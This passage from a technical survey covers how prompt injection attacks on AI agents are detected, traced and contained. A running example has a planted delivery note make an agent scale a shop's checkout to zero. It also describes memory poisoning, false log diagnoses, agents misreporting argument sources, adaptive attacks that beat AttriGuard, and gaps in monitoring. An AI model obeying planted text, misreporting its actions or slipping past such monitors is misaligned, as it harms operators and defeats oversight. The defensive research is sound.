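| Kasselman and colleagues | An agent, one identifier and a key | How to turn a task in plain language into permissions |
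| Prasad and colleagues | All the agents in a chain, in order | Whether any of them followed planted text |

Two other drafts cover narrower problems. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes using "act" consistently across different kinds of token. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) proposes independent identities for agents. According to Prakash, Ni and Liu's design links an agent to its owner but doesn't cover longer chains.

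IETF drafts expire after six months unless renewed, and many never become standards. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has progressed further than most, because the IETF's working group on workload identity adopted it and replaced it with its own version.

### Identity signals a monitor can use

Once each agent has its own name in the logs, a monitor can learn what that agent normally does. Podala Narasimha suggests alerts for new verbs, new namespaces, unusual call rates and jumps in denied calls. The audience in a token request is another signal because it shows which service an agent is trying to reach before it connects.

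| Signal | Example | Would the attack on the shop trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| New verb | An agent that only reads and updates tries to delete | No, the agent has updated services before |
| New namespace | The agent opens the payroll system's settings | No, the agent normally works on checkout |
| Unusual audience | The agent requests a token for the billing service | No, the agent uses its usual tool server |
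| Unusual call rate | Hundreds of changes within a minute | No, the attack needs only one change |
| Jump in denied calls | The agent tries several forbidden operations | Only if a rule forbids zero copies |

Podala Narasimha calls a jump in denied calls a strong sign of an injection attempt, but gives no measurements for this or the other signals. The usefulness of this signal depends on how tight the agent's permissions are. If an agent may do almost anything, an attack produces no denials. Tighter permissions make denials more likely during an attack, but also when an agent guesses the wrong namespace during a legitimate investigation.

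The first three signals should work better for an agent with a narrow job. An agent that only reads logs does not need to update anything, so a single update would justify an alarm. An operations agent has a broader job, and many of its legitimate repairs will be the first of their kind.

Elastic, which sells log-search software, already supplies a rule that detects callers impersonating a privileged identity. In *Kubernetes API Request Impersonating Privileged Identity*, Elastic advises investigators to compare the real caller with the impersonated identity and check whether the caller had permission. Elastic has a similar rule for Google's Kubernetes service, which stores the impersonated identity in a different field. Alerts from GuardDuty, Amazon's threat detection service, also have fields for both identities, according to Amazon Web Services' *KubernetesUserDetails*.

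Elastic's Kubernetes rule runs every five minutes, so it could detect a change to checkout only after the fact. Elastic warns that security scanners, emergency administration tools and approved programs can trigger the rule, and advises operators to exclude expected callers. If Dana were an administrator, the shop's tool server might trigger the rule every time it acted for her. Excluding the tool server would stop these false alarms, but the rule would also miss requests the server made during an attack.

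Identity signals are more promising against attacks that use stolen credentials, which the attack on the shop does not. If an injection made an agent send its token to an attacker, the attacker's requests would probably come from an unfamiliar network address, and proof tokens could block them.

### Valid credentials and planted text

Otsuka and colleagues write that the basic limit of these methods is that they authenticate the "container" and not the "content". SPIRE can confirm that the operations agent's pod runs the right image under the right service account, and this is still true after the agent reads the delivery note. The agent keeps its private key, its certificate still renews, and the authorization server still issues tokens to it.

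With every measure in place, the shop's records would show that the deployment agent scaled checkout to zero, that the operations agent had passed it the task, and that both were acting for Dana. The records would be correct, but Dana had only asked why orders were failing. The customer who wrote the delivery note would not appear in "sub" or "act", because they never signed in to the shop's systems or gave an agent any authority.

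In the attack on ServiceNow, a delegated token would likewise have identified the administrator and the agents, but not the author of the malicious ticket.

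## Tracing a harmful action back to the text that caused it

Once the shop's operators notice that checkout is down, they need to find out which program made the change, on whose authority it acted, and what text led the agent to ask for it. Process ancestry and the Kubernetes audit log help identify the program, and a token's "sub" and "act" claims name the user and the agent. The text is harder to find, and until the operators trace the outage to the delivery note, they can't delete the note, look for copies or block the customer who sent it.

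A text can cause an action without justifying it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, draws this distinction using the example of a false memory that makes an agent act but supports nothing. An investigator would find no log line that justified scaling the checkout service to zero, so it is more useful to look for the line that influenced the agent.

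Some methods record where each argument of a tool call came from. Others check whether the agent would still make the same call if outside text had less influence on it.

### Following each argument to its source

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) describes a defence that tracks where the data in each tool call came from. The operator first sorts the agent's tools into action tools, which change something (for instance, by sending an email), and retrieval tools, which only read. A retrieval tool counts as untrusted if outsiders can write the content it returns. Whenever the agent calls a tool, it must also state the source of each argument (the user's request or an earlier call) and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. Agent-Sentry removes these extra fields before the tool runs.

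The statements form a provenance graph. Its nodes are the user's request and the tool calls, and an arrow runs from each source to the call that used it. From this graph Agent-Sentry calculates the untrusted hop depth of each argument, which is the longest chain of consecutive untrusted retrievals behind its value. The depth of an argument is the largest number that any of its sources contributes:

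- A source contributes 0 if it is the user's request or a trusted tool.
- An untrusted retrieval contributes 1 + the largest depth among its own arguments.

Suppose the shop's agent searches the logs using words from Dana's request. It finds a log line that mentions ticket 512 and reads that ticket, which contains an instruction to scale checkout to zero.

| Argument | Source | Depth |
|---|---|---|
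| Search words | Dana's request | 0 |
| Ticket number 512 | Log search, untrusted | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Zero copies | Ticket, untrusted | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Sequeira and Iqbal treat a depth of 2 or more as a sign that an attacker has passed a value through several sources to hide its origin. In the original attack on the shop, the zero comes straight from the log search, so its depth is only 1, as it would be in many legitimate repairs. The count also restarts after a trusted tool. If the operators had marked the ticket system as trusted because only staff and agents write to it, the zero in the table would have a depth of 0, even if an agent had copied the ticket's text from the delivery note.

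Hop depth is one of 17 features that a classifier uses to allow a call, block it or mark it as ambiguous. For ambiguous calls, Agent-Sentry checks whether certain arguments, such as account numbers, match values from earlier harmless runs and come from trusted sources. If the call is still ambiguous, a language model compares it with the user's request.

The agent reports the sources itself, so a hijacked agent could misreport them. As a check, Agent-Sentry searches the untrusted results for the value of each argument. To avoid chance matches, it skips values shorter than three characters, so it would skip the zero in the shop's scaling call.

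### Comparing the source with the user's request

Agent-Sentry learns from earlier runs which sources are normal. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) proposes AuthGraph, which works out which sources the user's request allows. AuthGraph builds two graphs. For the authorization graph, a planning model reads only the user's request and the list of tools, then writes the expected steps and the permitted source of each important argument. An attacker can't influence this plan, because the planner hasn't read any outside text. The execution graph records what the agent did.

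In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel. An attacker has added a fake offer with the flight code EVIL-123 to a hotel listing, and the agent tries to book that flight. Booking a flight is part of the task, so a check on the tool's name alone would allow the call. But the plan requires the flight code to come from the flight search, which returned only FL-456 and FL-789, so AuthGraph blocks the booking.

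The model that builds the execution graph reads the attacker's text, so it might record the wrong source. AuthGraph therefore takes only the list of tool calls from that graph and looks for the arguments in the original tool results. When a task depends on what the agent finds along the way, the planner can extend the plan after reading a tool result, but only with tools that it approved at the start.

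Whether AuthGraph could stop the attack on the shop would depend on what Dana had asked for. If she asked only why orders were failing, the plan would not need to include the scaling tool, and AuthGraph could block the call. If she asked the agent to fix the problem, the plan would probably have to permit scaling, with the number of copies based on the logs. AuthGraph would then have a model look for an injected instruction that demanded this number and quote it. The model might well quote the delivery note, which is a direct order, but it would have more trouble with a false diagnosis like those used in the AIOpsDoom attacks.

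### Testing whether outside text caused the call

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, test the cause. They argue against asking the agent why it made a call, because a hijacked model can invent a convincing reason. Their system, AttriGuard, runs the agent's model a second time before each tool call:

1. The agent proposes a call.
2. Another model rewrites the outside content to make it less commanding. It turns code-like structures into prose and orders into reports, so "scale checkout to zero" might become "the note says that someone should scale checkout to zero".
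3. The agent's model runs again with the same past actions and the rewritten content.
4. If the same call reappears, AttriGuard lets it run. If the tool doesn't reappear, AttriGuard blocks the call. If only the arguments differ, a judging model decides whether the call still fits the user's task.

The second run reuses the agent's past actions so that the two runs don't diverge for unrelated reasons. The main run keeps the original content because rewriting it can damage details the agent needs.

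He and colleagues define the quantity they would ideally measure as the control effect of outside content on a call:

control effect = log p − log p₀

Here p is the probability of the call with the original content, and p₀ is its probability when that content supplies facts but cannot direct the agent. Suppose the agent would scale checkout to zero with probability 0.90 after reading the delivery note, but only 0.03 after reading a neutral version. The control effect is ln(0.90 ÷ 0.03), or about 3.4. For a repair that the agent would make anyway, with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.85, the control effect is about 0.06. Providers of closed models don't usually reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard instead checks whether the call reappears.

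AttriGuard rewrites all the outside content together, so a blocked call shows that some outside text was responsible, but not which text. *CausalArmor* (2026) instead removes one passage at a time and measures how much the agent's action depends on it. *TracLLM* (2025) and *AttnTrace* (2025) start from an output that someone has already identified as bad and search a long context for the texts that led to it. *AttnTrace* suggests that a defender who can't access the original model could run the search on an open model.

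### How the three defences scored

All three defences have results on AgentDojo, and two also have results on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. The table shows how often attacks succeeded and how many harmless tasks the agent completed, with and without each defence.

| Test | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, with defence | Harmless tasks, no defence | Harmless tasks, with defence |
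|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry, its own dataset | 100% | 3.2% | 100% | 96.4% |
| Agent-Sentry, AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 100% | 9.1% | 100% | 64.4% |
| AuthGraph, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 40% | 1% | 79% | 76% |
| AuthGraph, AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 39% | 2% | 53% | 51% |
| AttriGuard, AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 0% | 58% | 67% |
| AttriGuard, AgentDojo, Llama 3.3 70B | 15% | 0% | 60% | 54% |

Agent-Sentry's rows start at 100% because Sequeira and Iqbal replayed recorded sessions and kept only successful attacks and completed tasks. AuthGraph's rates cover all attempts, including those that would have failed anyway. Of the attacks that would have succeeded, AuthGraph let through roughly 2.5% on AgentDojo (1 ÷ 40) and 5% on AgentDyn (2 ÷ 39), so its lead over Agent-Sentry is smaller than it appears in the table.

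False alarms are Agent-Sentry's main weakness. Sequeira and Iqbal found that it interrupted 3.6% of the harmless sessions in their own dataset of 5,380 sessions. The rate rose to 35.6% when they trained it on that dataset and tested it on the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks. Many of those tasks require the agent to take a detail such as an account number from a file, so the correct value has the same kind of source as an injected one. An operations agent is in much the same position because most of what it acts on comes from logs.

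A version of Agent-Sentry that uses rules instead of the trained classifier did better on the original tasks, blocking 95.0% of attacks and interrupting 20.9% of harmless sessions. The paper's abstract gives a more favourable result for these benchmarks, with 94.3% of attacks blocked and 4.9% of harmless sessions interrupted. But Sequeira and Iqbal fitted the rules to the same sessions they tested them on, so that result doesn't predict how the system would do on new ones.

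AuthGraph and AttriGuard report no separate false positive rate, but task completion gives some idea of how much the defenses disrupt legitimate work. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, AuthGraph cut the share of AgentDyn tasks completed from 50% to 37%. AttriGuard lowered Llama's completion rate by about 20 percentage points on travel tasks, which can need up to 18 tool calls. Each call has to pass the test, so a long task has more chances to fail it. The rise in completion with Gemini is nine of 92 tasks, and may come partly from an instruction AttriGuard adds about grouping tool calls.

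These methods differ widely in how much time they add. Agent-Sentry added an average of 0.07 seconds per session on its own dataset, because it needed the language model for only 3.1% of decisions. AuthGraph raised the average time per task from 5.3 to 9.9 seconds and used about four times as many tokens. AttriGuard raised the average time per task from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds with Gemini and from 14.2 to 41.2 seconds with Llama.

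Only AttriGuard was tested against attacks that adapted to the defence. In tests by He and colleagues, an automated search used information about how AttriGuard worked and which calls it blocked, and could make up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The search succeeded in four cases with Gemini (6.6%) and six with Llama (9.8%). Against three other defences on Gemini, it succeeded in 30% to 82% of cases. Raising the limit to 500 attempts produced no further successes against AttriGuard on Gemini. Sequeira and Iqbal tried three standard wordings of the injections, none of them adapted to Agent-Sentry, which blocked 90.8% to 92.3% of the injections with each wording. The AuthGraph experiments used the benchmarks' existing attacks.

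Every attack that beat AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The search had reduced the injection to a hint that the site had more information. Looking up more information is a plausible part of many tasks, so the agent visited the site even after AttriGuard had weakened the text. The false diagnoses in the AIOpsDoom attacks would also look relevant to the task. A rewritten log line that merely reports an outdated web server might still lead the agent to install the attacker's upgrade. He and colleagues didn't test AttriGuard on attacks of this kind.

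The tests also leave out some attacks that matter for operations agents. All three defences ignore attacks that change only the agent's written answer, though the AIOpsDoom tests measured success by such changes. In their tests, He and colleagues also removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases, either for that reason or because the user had let outside content decide what the agent should do, for example by telling it to complete a to-do list in a file. Wang, Li and Tian removed two successful AgentDyn attacks for similar reasons. In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to invite Alice using the email address in a file, but an attacker has put a different address there. The address comes from the permitted source with or without the attack, so AuthGraph can't tell the two runs apart. About 40% of the AgentDyn tasks require the agent to trust outside content in this way, as does any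 request to fix whatever problems it finds in the logs.

### Tracing after an incident

The three defences check a call before it runs. After an incident, the operators already know which call did the damage and can work backwards from it. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this. It goes back through the agent's log from the harmful call to the most recent user request, and connects the calls in between that serve the same goal. It then marks the calls that the request doesn't cover and traces them back to the tool result that introduced the attacker's instruction.

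Following arguments alone would miss some of these connections. In one of the paper's examples, a web page makes an agent register an attacker's login key with a code repository and later clear its own memory. The call that clears the memory has no arguments, so no data links it to the key registration. AgentTracer uses the agent's written reasoning to connect the two.

Yao and colleagues mixed logs of successful attacks with 1,800 harmless user requests and 9,000 harmless tool calls. AgentTracer found the correct entry point in 94.17% of cases, and 93.56% of the steps it assigned to the attack were part of it. In the shop, the entry point would be the log search. The agent's log can't trace the attack any further, so the operators would still have to find out which returned line caused it and who sent that line.

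An instruction can also stay in the agent's memory between sessions. NeuroTaint, the system presented in *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026), labels everything the agent stores with its outside source and recovers the label when the agent later retrieves the item. It then checks whether the stored content reappears in a sensitive call, even in different words. If it doesn't, NeuroTaint tests whether the agent would have made the call without that content. On 400 scenarios that Cai and colleagues built from 20 agent frameworks, NeuroTaint had a precision of 92.1% and a recall of 93.5%. But the labels depend on records of the agent's own reads and writes, and in the shop, the checkout service wrote the delivery note to the log store without involving an agent.

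### The attack on the shop in five records

Suppose Dana asks the operations agent to fix the failing orders, and every part of the shop keeps the records it should. The times and identifiers here are invented, and real identifiers are much longer.

| Time | Record | Main contents | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Web request | An order with the delivery note, and the customer's network address | Trace 7c1e |
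| 09:14:02 | Log store | Line 88213, a checkout error that includes the note | Trace 7c1e |
| 09:40:10 | Agent trace | Dana's request, a log search and a scaling call | Trace b90d |
| 09:40:31 | Token | "sub" is Dana, "act" is the operations agent | Token 4fa2 |
| 09:40:32 | Kubernetes audit log | The tool server, acting for Dana, sets checkout to zero copies | Entry 51c8 |

The operators start at the bottom with entry 51c8, which confirms that Kubernetes accepted the change. The agent's trace alone can't confirm this. *ExecWeave* (2026) argues similarly for operating-system records, because a program's span may describe an action that never took effect.

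The operators can link the audit entry to the token and the agent's trace by matching names and times, or by using the tool server's log if it stores all three identifiers together. Matching by time becomes unreliable if Dana has two sessions open at once. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) cites research that found that different delegations can leave identical audit logs and traces.

The operators then follow trace b90d to the log search. OpenTelemetry leaves out tool results by default, so they know only that the agent read something from the logs at 09:40. They have no identifier that they could follow further back.

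The gap comes from how services pass trace identifiers along. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) explains that they use a request header called traceparent, which the W3C Trace Context standard defines. The customer's order carries trace 7c1e to the checkout service, which sends the identifier on to the log store with the error. The trace ends there, because the log store doesn't send the line to anyone. Twenty-six minutes later, Dana's request starts trace b90d. The agent's search reaches the log store with b90d in its header, and the log store returns the line as ordinary data. Because the failed order is recorded under 7c1e and the outage under b90d, a search for either identifier doesn't find both events.

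### Joining the two traces

A content hash, a short code computed from the text, can connect the agent's trace to the stored delivery note, because identical texts give identical codes. The log store could hash each note when it stores it, and the tool server could hash each note that a search returns and add the hash to the agent's trace. The operators would look up the hash from the agent's trace, b90d, find line 88213 in the log store and get the customer's address from trace 7c1e. The agent's trace wouldn't have to contain the note itself, which might be private.

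The hash no longer matches if any software shortens or reformats the note, or if an agent rewords it for another agent, as the AgentWorm agents did. A hash therefore works best for the first step, from the log store to the agent.

OpenTelemetry's span links offer a more direct connection. *Spanergy* (2026) describes how they work with message queues, where the sender and the receiver may not know each other. The message carries the identifier of the sender's span. When the receiver picks up the message, it starts its own span and adds a link to the sender's. A log line could carry the same information. If the checkout service stored its trace and span identifiers with line 88213, the tool server could copy them into the span for the log search:

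```json
{
  "trace_id": "b90d",
  "name": "search_logs",
  "links": [
    {
      "trace_id": "7c1e",
      "span_id": "03ab",
      "attributes": { "log_line": 88213, "note_hash": "e41f" }
    }
  ]
}
```

The operators could then go straight from the agent's trace to the order. The tool server would have to take the identifiers from separate fields in the log store, never from the logged text, because an attacker could write a false identifier into the delivery note. The operators also couldn't follow the link if the shop keeps only a sample of its traces and has discarded trace 7c1e, although the log line would remain.

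Links and hashes show which lines the agent read, but not which of them changed its decision. If a search returned 200 lines, the operators could rerun the model without one line at a time and see when the scaling call disappears, which takes up to 200 runs. If a single line is responsible, they could instead keep testing half of the remaining lines, which takes about eight runs (2⁸ = 256). A model's answers vary, so each test might need several repetitions.

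Planting many copies of a note, as AIOpsDoom does, would defeat both searches, because removing one copy leaves the others in place. The operators could use the hashes to remove all identical notes together.

### A unified graph for audits

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting all the evidence about an agent into one graph, called Agent-BOM after the "bill of materials" that lists a program's components. Some nodes represent lasting parts of the agent, such as its model, tools and long-term memory. Others represent parts of a single run, such as the goal, the context, a decision or an action. Edges record how nodes affect one another, for instance when an action writes to memory or one agent delegates a task to another. Each node can have attributes such as its source, trust level and trace identifier.

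An auditor starts at a suspicious node, follows the edges back to its origin and forward to its effects, and applies rules to decide whether the path is an attack. For memory poisoning, the rules require an untrusted source, a write to the agent's memory or context, and a later decision or action that uses the stored text.

Li and colleagues built Agent-BOM graphs for OpenClaw agents running on GPT-5 and staged four attacks. In one, the attacker disguised a command to delete the agent's workspace as a maintenance rule. The agent saved the rule in its long-term memory, then retrieved it in a later session and deleted the workspace. The graph connected the two sessions because the researchers' plugin had recorded both the write to memory and the later read.

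The graph of the shop's attack would still have a gap, because the checkout service stored the delivery note and a plugin inside the agent can't observe that. The graph would record the log search result as external content, and the path back would end there. Agent-BOM has a field that could hold trace identifier 7c1e, but other software would have to supply it, as with a span link. Li and colleagues acknowledge that asynchronous communication and chains of external services make attacks harder to trace.

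The four cases show that the graph can represent such attacks, but the researchers report no detection rate or false positive rate. They also assume that attackers can't alter the records used to build the graph. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that few of the systems they surveyed have any reported protection against such tampering.

None of these methods has results from an attack that crossed separately running cloud services. The benchmarks for Agent-Sentry, AuthGraph and AttriGuard simulate the services that an agent uses, and AgentTracer used logs from similar simulations. Each NeuroTaint scenario follows the log of an agent framework. Agent-BOM's largest test had three cooperating agents, all inside OpenClaw. None of the 26 benchmarks and datasets that Wang, Zhang and colleagues catalogued evaluates the complete chain of provenance within an agent's run. The path from the shop's audit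 log to the customer's order extends beyond that run at both ends.

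## How complete monitoring systems are put together

Reconstructing the attack on the shop required records from the web server, the log store, the agent, the token issuer and Kubernetes. A working monitoring system has to collect records like these as events happen, block some actions before they take effect, and let operators shut down a hijacked agent. Published designs differ mainly in where they place sensors and how much they rely on detection.

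### Four places for a sensor

| Sensor | What it can record | What it misses | What it must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's code | The model's full input and output, memory writes, tool calls | What a script does once it starts, and whether a service carried out a request | The code around the model |
| Agent gateway | Each tool call with its arguments, caller and result | Calls that go around the gateway, and the model's reasoning | The gateway, its rules and the network settings that force calls through it |
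| Kernel | Processes, files and connections, plus model traffic if the sensor hooks the encryption library, as AgentSight does | Why the agent acted, and effects on other machines | The kernel and the sensor's own privileged program |
| Cloud platform's audit log | Changes requested from the platform, and the account behind each one | The text the agent read, and which agent used a shared account | The platform and its logging settings |

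In the shop, a sensor in the agent's code or at the gateway could record both the delivery note and the request for zero copies. Only the audit log would confirm that Kubernetes accepted the change, so the operators need at least two of the four.

The sensor in the agent's code records the most, but designers disagree about whether to trust it. Podala Narasimha treats the whole agent process as hostile. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* trusts the code around the model, which it calls the harness, and assumes that an attacker can influence only what the model reads and writes. This assumption is reasonable for an agent whose tools run on other machines, but riskier for a coding agent that can run shell commands in the same container as the harness. Sending each record immediately to a store that the agent can't change at least protects the records made before a takeover.

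A gateway's records are complete only if the agent has no other way to act. Podala Narasimha therefore gives agent pods no network route to the Kubernetes API and keeps the credentials for changing the system in tool servers behind the gateway. Gateway records can also lack detail. According to a detection rule reposted on detection.fyi, failed calls through the gateway in Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, can be attributed only to the gateway, not to a particular tool or caller. A burst of failures could therefore mean that an attacker is probing a tool or that the tool is broken for everyone.

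### Seven layers on Kubernetes

In a framework published in October 2026, Podala Narasimha assumes that some injections will succeed and that the attacker will then choose every tool call. The framework's seven layers cover identity, permissions, isolation of generated code, network access, the tool gateway, data and secrets, and detection and response. Human approvals and spending limits apply across all of them.

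The paper follows a planted log line, much like the shop's delivery note, through these controls:

1. A reader agent with read-only tools reads the logs and passes a structured summary to a planner agent, which never receives the raw text.
2. If the planner still asks for zero copies, the gateway checks the argument against its policy and refuses the call.
3. If someone has misconfigured the gateway, a rule in the Kubernetes API refuses the change.
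4. The refused calls raise an alert.

The summary in the first step is the weakest control, because a reader agent that accepts a false diagnosis can repeat it in its own words. According to the paper, a hijacked agent can still write misleading summaries. The next two controls are stronger, but both check only for the number zero. A request for one copy would pass both, although in production the gateway would hold it until a person approved it.

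The sample Kubernetes rule also has a gap. It applies only to service accounts in the agents' namespace, but in the full design, tool servers in a different namespace make the changes. Podala Narasimha says elsewhere in the paper that the rules should cover both. An operator who copied the sample unchanged would lose the third step.

The detection layer combines kernel rules such as Tetragon's, baselines of each agent's activity in the audit log, and a kill switch. The paper includes a table that rates each layer against ten threats and lists detection as a primary control for only two: generated code that tries to escape its sandbox, and agents that repeat a harmful repair in a loop. Detection has a supporting role for six more, including hijacking through planted text, and no role against poisoned memory or false messages between agents, two of the ways an attack can spread.

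These ratings are the author's judgement. The paper reports no attack success rates, delays or costs, and nobody has shown that the layers fail independently. The paper proposes testing the layers by planting injections in a cluster's logs, tickets and tool descriptions, then measuring the results with each layer switched on and off.

### Five planes and one decision

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes another design that aims to stop the effects of an injection without recognising the injection. One component, the reasoning plane, decides whether an action may go ahead. Four other planes enforce the decision through controls that companies already have for networks, identities, machines and data. The action proceeds only if every plane that applies to it confirms that it has done its part.

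Ordinary policy engines judge each request separately. The reasoning plane also considers what happened earlier in the session, so it can forbid an agent from sending anything outside the company after it has read confidential material. And it considers everyone in the chain of delegation. An agent's authority is the set of permissions that all of them share:

- Dana may read logs, scale services and delete services.
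- The operations agent may read logs and scale services.
- The deployment agent may scale and delete services.
- Acting for the other two, the deployment agent may therefore only scale services.

Besides allowing or refusing an action, the reasoning plane can pause it, refer it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, change the action's arguments, postpone it until a condition holds, or reverse it afterwards. It can intervene at seven points, from when the agent forms a plan to when the audit record is written. Every decision leaves a record that reveals later tampering, so a refused action becomes evidence of a possible attack even if no detector flagged the text that prompted it.

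The shared permissions still allow the request for zero copies, so the shop's operators would need another rule, such as one that refers any request for fewer than three copies to a person.

Tallam built and tested only the decision-making core. It took less than ten microseconds per decision, calculated authority correctly in every trial, and produced records from which its decisions could be reconstructed. Only worked examples support the claim that the architecture stops seven kinds of threat, because Tallam has not yet run the whole system with a live agent.

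### What to log at each stage

In their February 2026 position paper on threat monitoring, Zhang and colleagues divide an application's work into eight stages and specify what to log for 14 kinds of threat. The table gives examples.

| Stage | What happens | Examples of what to log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user submits a prompt | The raw text and any invisible characters |
| 2 | The application asks which tools are available | Unexpected fields or very long text in the reply |
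| 3 | The model receives the prompt and may search documents or memory | The source, rank and hash of each retrieved passage |
| 4 | The model proposes tool calls | Signs of context left over from another session |
| 5 | The application runs the tools | Unusual arguments, and powerful calls started by low-privilege users |
| 6 | The application assembles the final prompt | The position of outside text in the prompt |
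| 7 | The model writes its answer | Sensitive data that a filter detected but didn't remove |
| 8 | The application delivers the answer | Whether a person approved it, and how soon anyone reversed it |

The position of text in the prompt matters in the sixth stage because models are more likely to follow text near the end. An agent may repeat the third, fourth and fifth stages many times before it finishes.

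For prompt injection, the paper concentrates on incoming text and recommends looking for commands, fake separators between data and instructions, and sudden changes to a document. These checks would probably miss the false diagnoses in the AIOpsDoom attacks. The argument check, which the paper lists under application misuse, would be more useful to the shop. It compares each argument with earlier ones. If a payment tool usually sends less than $1,000, for example, the check blocks a request to send far more. It would also catch a request for zero copies if no past repair had requested zero.

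Having a language model inspect every stage would slow the application down. Zhang and colleagues suggest starting with fixed checks that take little compute and using a model only for risky or unclear cases. They didn't build the system, so its detection rate and overhead are unknown.

### Auditing what moves between an agent's stores

Logging each stage can still miss changes in the agent's memory. Suppose the shop's agent saves a false diagnosis from a log line and later merges it with other memories. If the merged note no longer records that the claim came from a stranger, the agent may treat it as company policy. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, published in November 2026, cites research in which merging memories removed the limits on how a claim could be used in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

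The paper therefore places a check wherever information moves between the agent's context, its session history, its long-term memory and the outside world. There are eight such points:

- reading outside content
- loading instructions and memories
- shortening the context
- writing to memory
- merging memories
- acting
- rolling back
- delegating

At each monitoring point, the harness records the content's source and hash, a trust label and the permission in use. Each record also includes a hash of the previous record, so a later edit or deletion breaks the chain of hashes.

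The researchers tested this on 240 multi-step runs. Half were harmless, and the rest each contained one of six kinds of fault, with 20 runs per kind.

| Records available | Faults found | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
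| Transfer records, all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The comparison favours the new records, because the researchers chose faults at the points their system monitors. In one, the agent reused a single approval after a rollback, which an ordinary trace has no field to record. Only one of the six kinds of fault was an indirect prompt injection. The results are better evidence of what ordinary traces leave out than of how many real attacks the system would catch. The system raised no false alarms in 120 harmless runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.5%.

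When the researchers removed the fields that link each piece of content to its source, the share of faulty steps correctly identified fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. Removing any other group of fields had a smaller effect. The fixed checks are also fast, with median times between 12.5 and 81.6 microseconds per transfer.

### How much to rely on detection

Zhang and colleagues call the lack of system-wide monitoring the primary barrier to trustworthy deployment. They argue that testing before release covers only the attacks that testers think of, that guardrails check one input or action at a time, and that no model will be perfectly safe. Podala Narasimha gives monitoring a smaller role, which is to shorten the time before anyone notices when preventive controls fail, as they sometimes will. Tallam's design doesn't depend on detecting injections.

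The more convincing view depends on the attack. In the shop, a single permitted call takes checkout offline within seconds, so a rule that blocks the call is more useful than an alarm afterwards. But somebody has to think of that rule beforehand. An agent that puts a false diagnosis in a report, or saves it in memory, may not break any rule. The operators would then depend on records of what the agent read and wrote.

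The two approaches also depend on each other. A refused call is a useful alarm only if someone is watching for it, and monitoring can reveal harmful actions that the rules should have covered. No published experiment compares spending money on one with spending it on the other.

### What companies sell

Amazon's threat detection service, GuardDuty, has an option called AI Protection. According to AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection*, it reads events about Bedrock, AgentCore and the model-building service SageMaker from CloudTrail, AWS's audit log. The events arrive through a channel whose settings the account owner can't modify, so detection doesn't depend on the customer configuring logging correctly. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* says each finding names the identity that invoked the model. In the shop, that would be the operations agent's usual identity.

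Classmethod's *GuardDuty AI Protection, which enables threat detection for AI-related services* (2026) describes a July trial in which the product, then in preview, detected the author's prompt injection attacks against Bedrock. The trial shows that the product can detect such attacks, but a single trial can't establish a detection rate.

AWS also connected its guardrails to AgentCore's gateway in June. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) says the guardrails can check the inputs of every call through the gateway and the outputs of every authorised action, so developers who use the gateway should no longer need separate code to check tool results. The *LogJack* tests have no score for these guardrails, so it is unknown how well they recognise attacks in logs.

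Microsoft offers real-time protection for agents built with Copilot Studio, but lists only near-real-time alerts for those built with Foundry, its platform for developers. These alerts could arrive after a harmful call has taken effect. Microsoft's Defender products also combine their signals into a single incident for analysts to investigate.

For agents that run on an employee's computer, Defender checks what the user types, each tool call before it runs, and whatever the tool returns. Microsoft states that this catches injections wherever they come from. The three checks cover the likely routes, but Defender may not recognise every attack that passes through them. Microsoft also says that Defender's alerts for cloud AI services rely partly on Prompt Shields. Prompt Shields flagged only one of the 32 attacks in *LogJack*.

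Podala Narasimha lists Container Threat Detection as the managed detection product for Google's Kubernetes service, alongside container monitors from AWS and Microsoft. Such monitors would record little of the attack on the shop. Google is ahead of Amazon in isolation, since it offers a managed sandbox for agent-written code that blocks network access by default, while Amazon's Kubernetes customers have to install and maintain their own. Google's text filter, Model Armor, flagged none of the *LogJack* attacks.

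The security company CrowdStrike sells a sensor that captures calls to models from applications on Kubernetes, provided the applications use software compatible with OpenAI's interface. *Falcon AIDR Detects Threats at the Prompt Layer in Kubernetes AI Applications* says analysts can combine the sensor's alerts with identity and container records. The sensor's advantage over a proxy is that customers don't have to reroute their traffic. CrowdStrike also says proxies can't reliably identify malicious intent because they don't understand the text, but a proxy that receives the full text could run the same classifier. CrowdStrike gives no test figures, and its sample attack tells the model to "ignore previous instructions", the kind of wording that failed in the AIOpsDoom experiments.

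### When the investigator is also a model

Some monitoring products use an agent to investigate alarms. InfoQ's *AWS Launches Amazon GuardDuty Investigation Agent to Automate Threat Triage* (2026) describes an agent that combines GuardDuty's findings with 90 days of activity logs and information about the affected systems, then writes a report. Holmes, in *Introducing the Amazon GuardDuty investigation agent*, says the agent cuts an investigation from hours to minutes, which is AWS's own claim about its product. Any agent that investigates alarms this way has to read logs that may contain the attacker's text.

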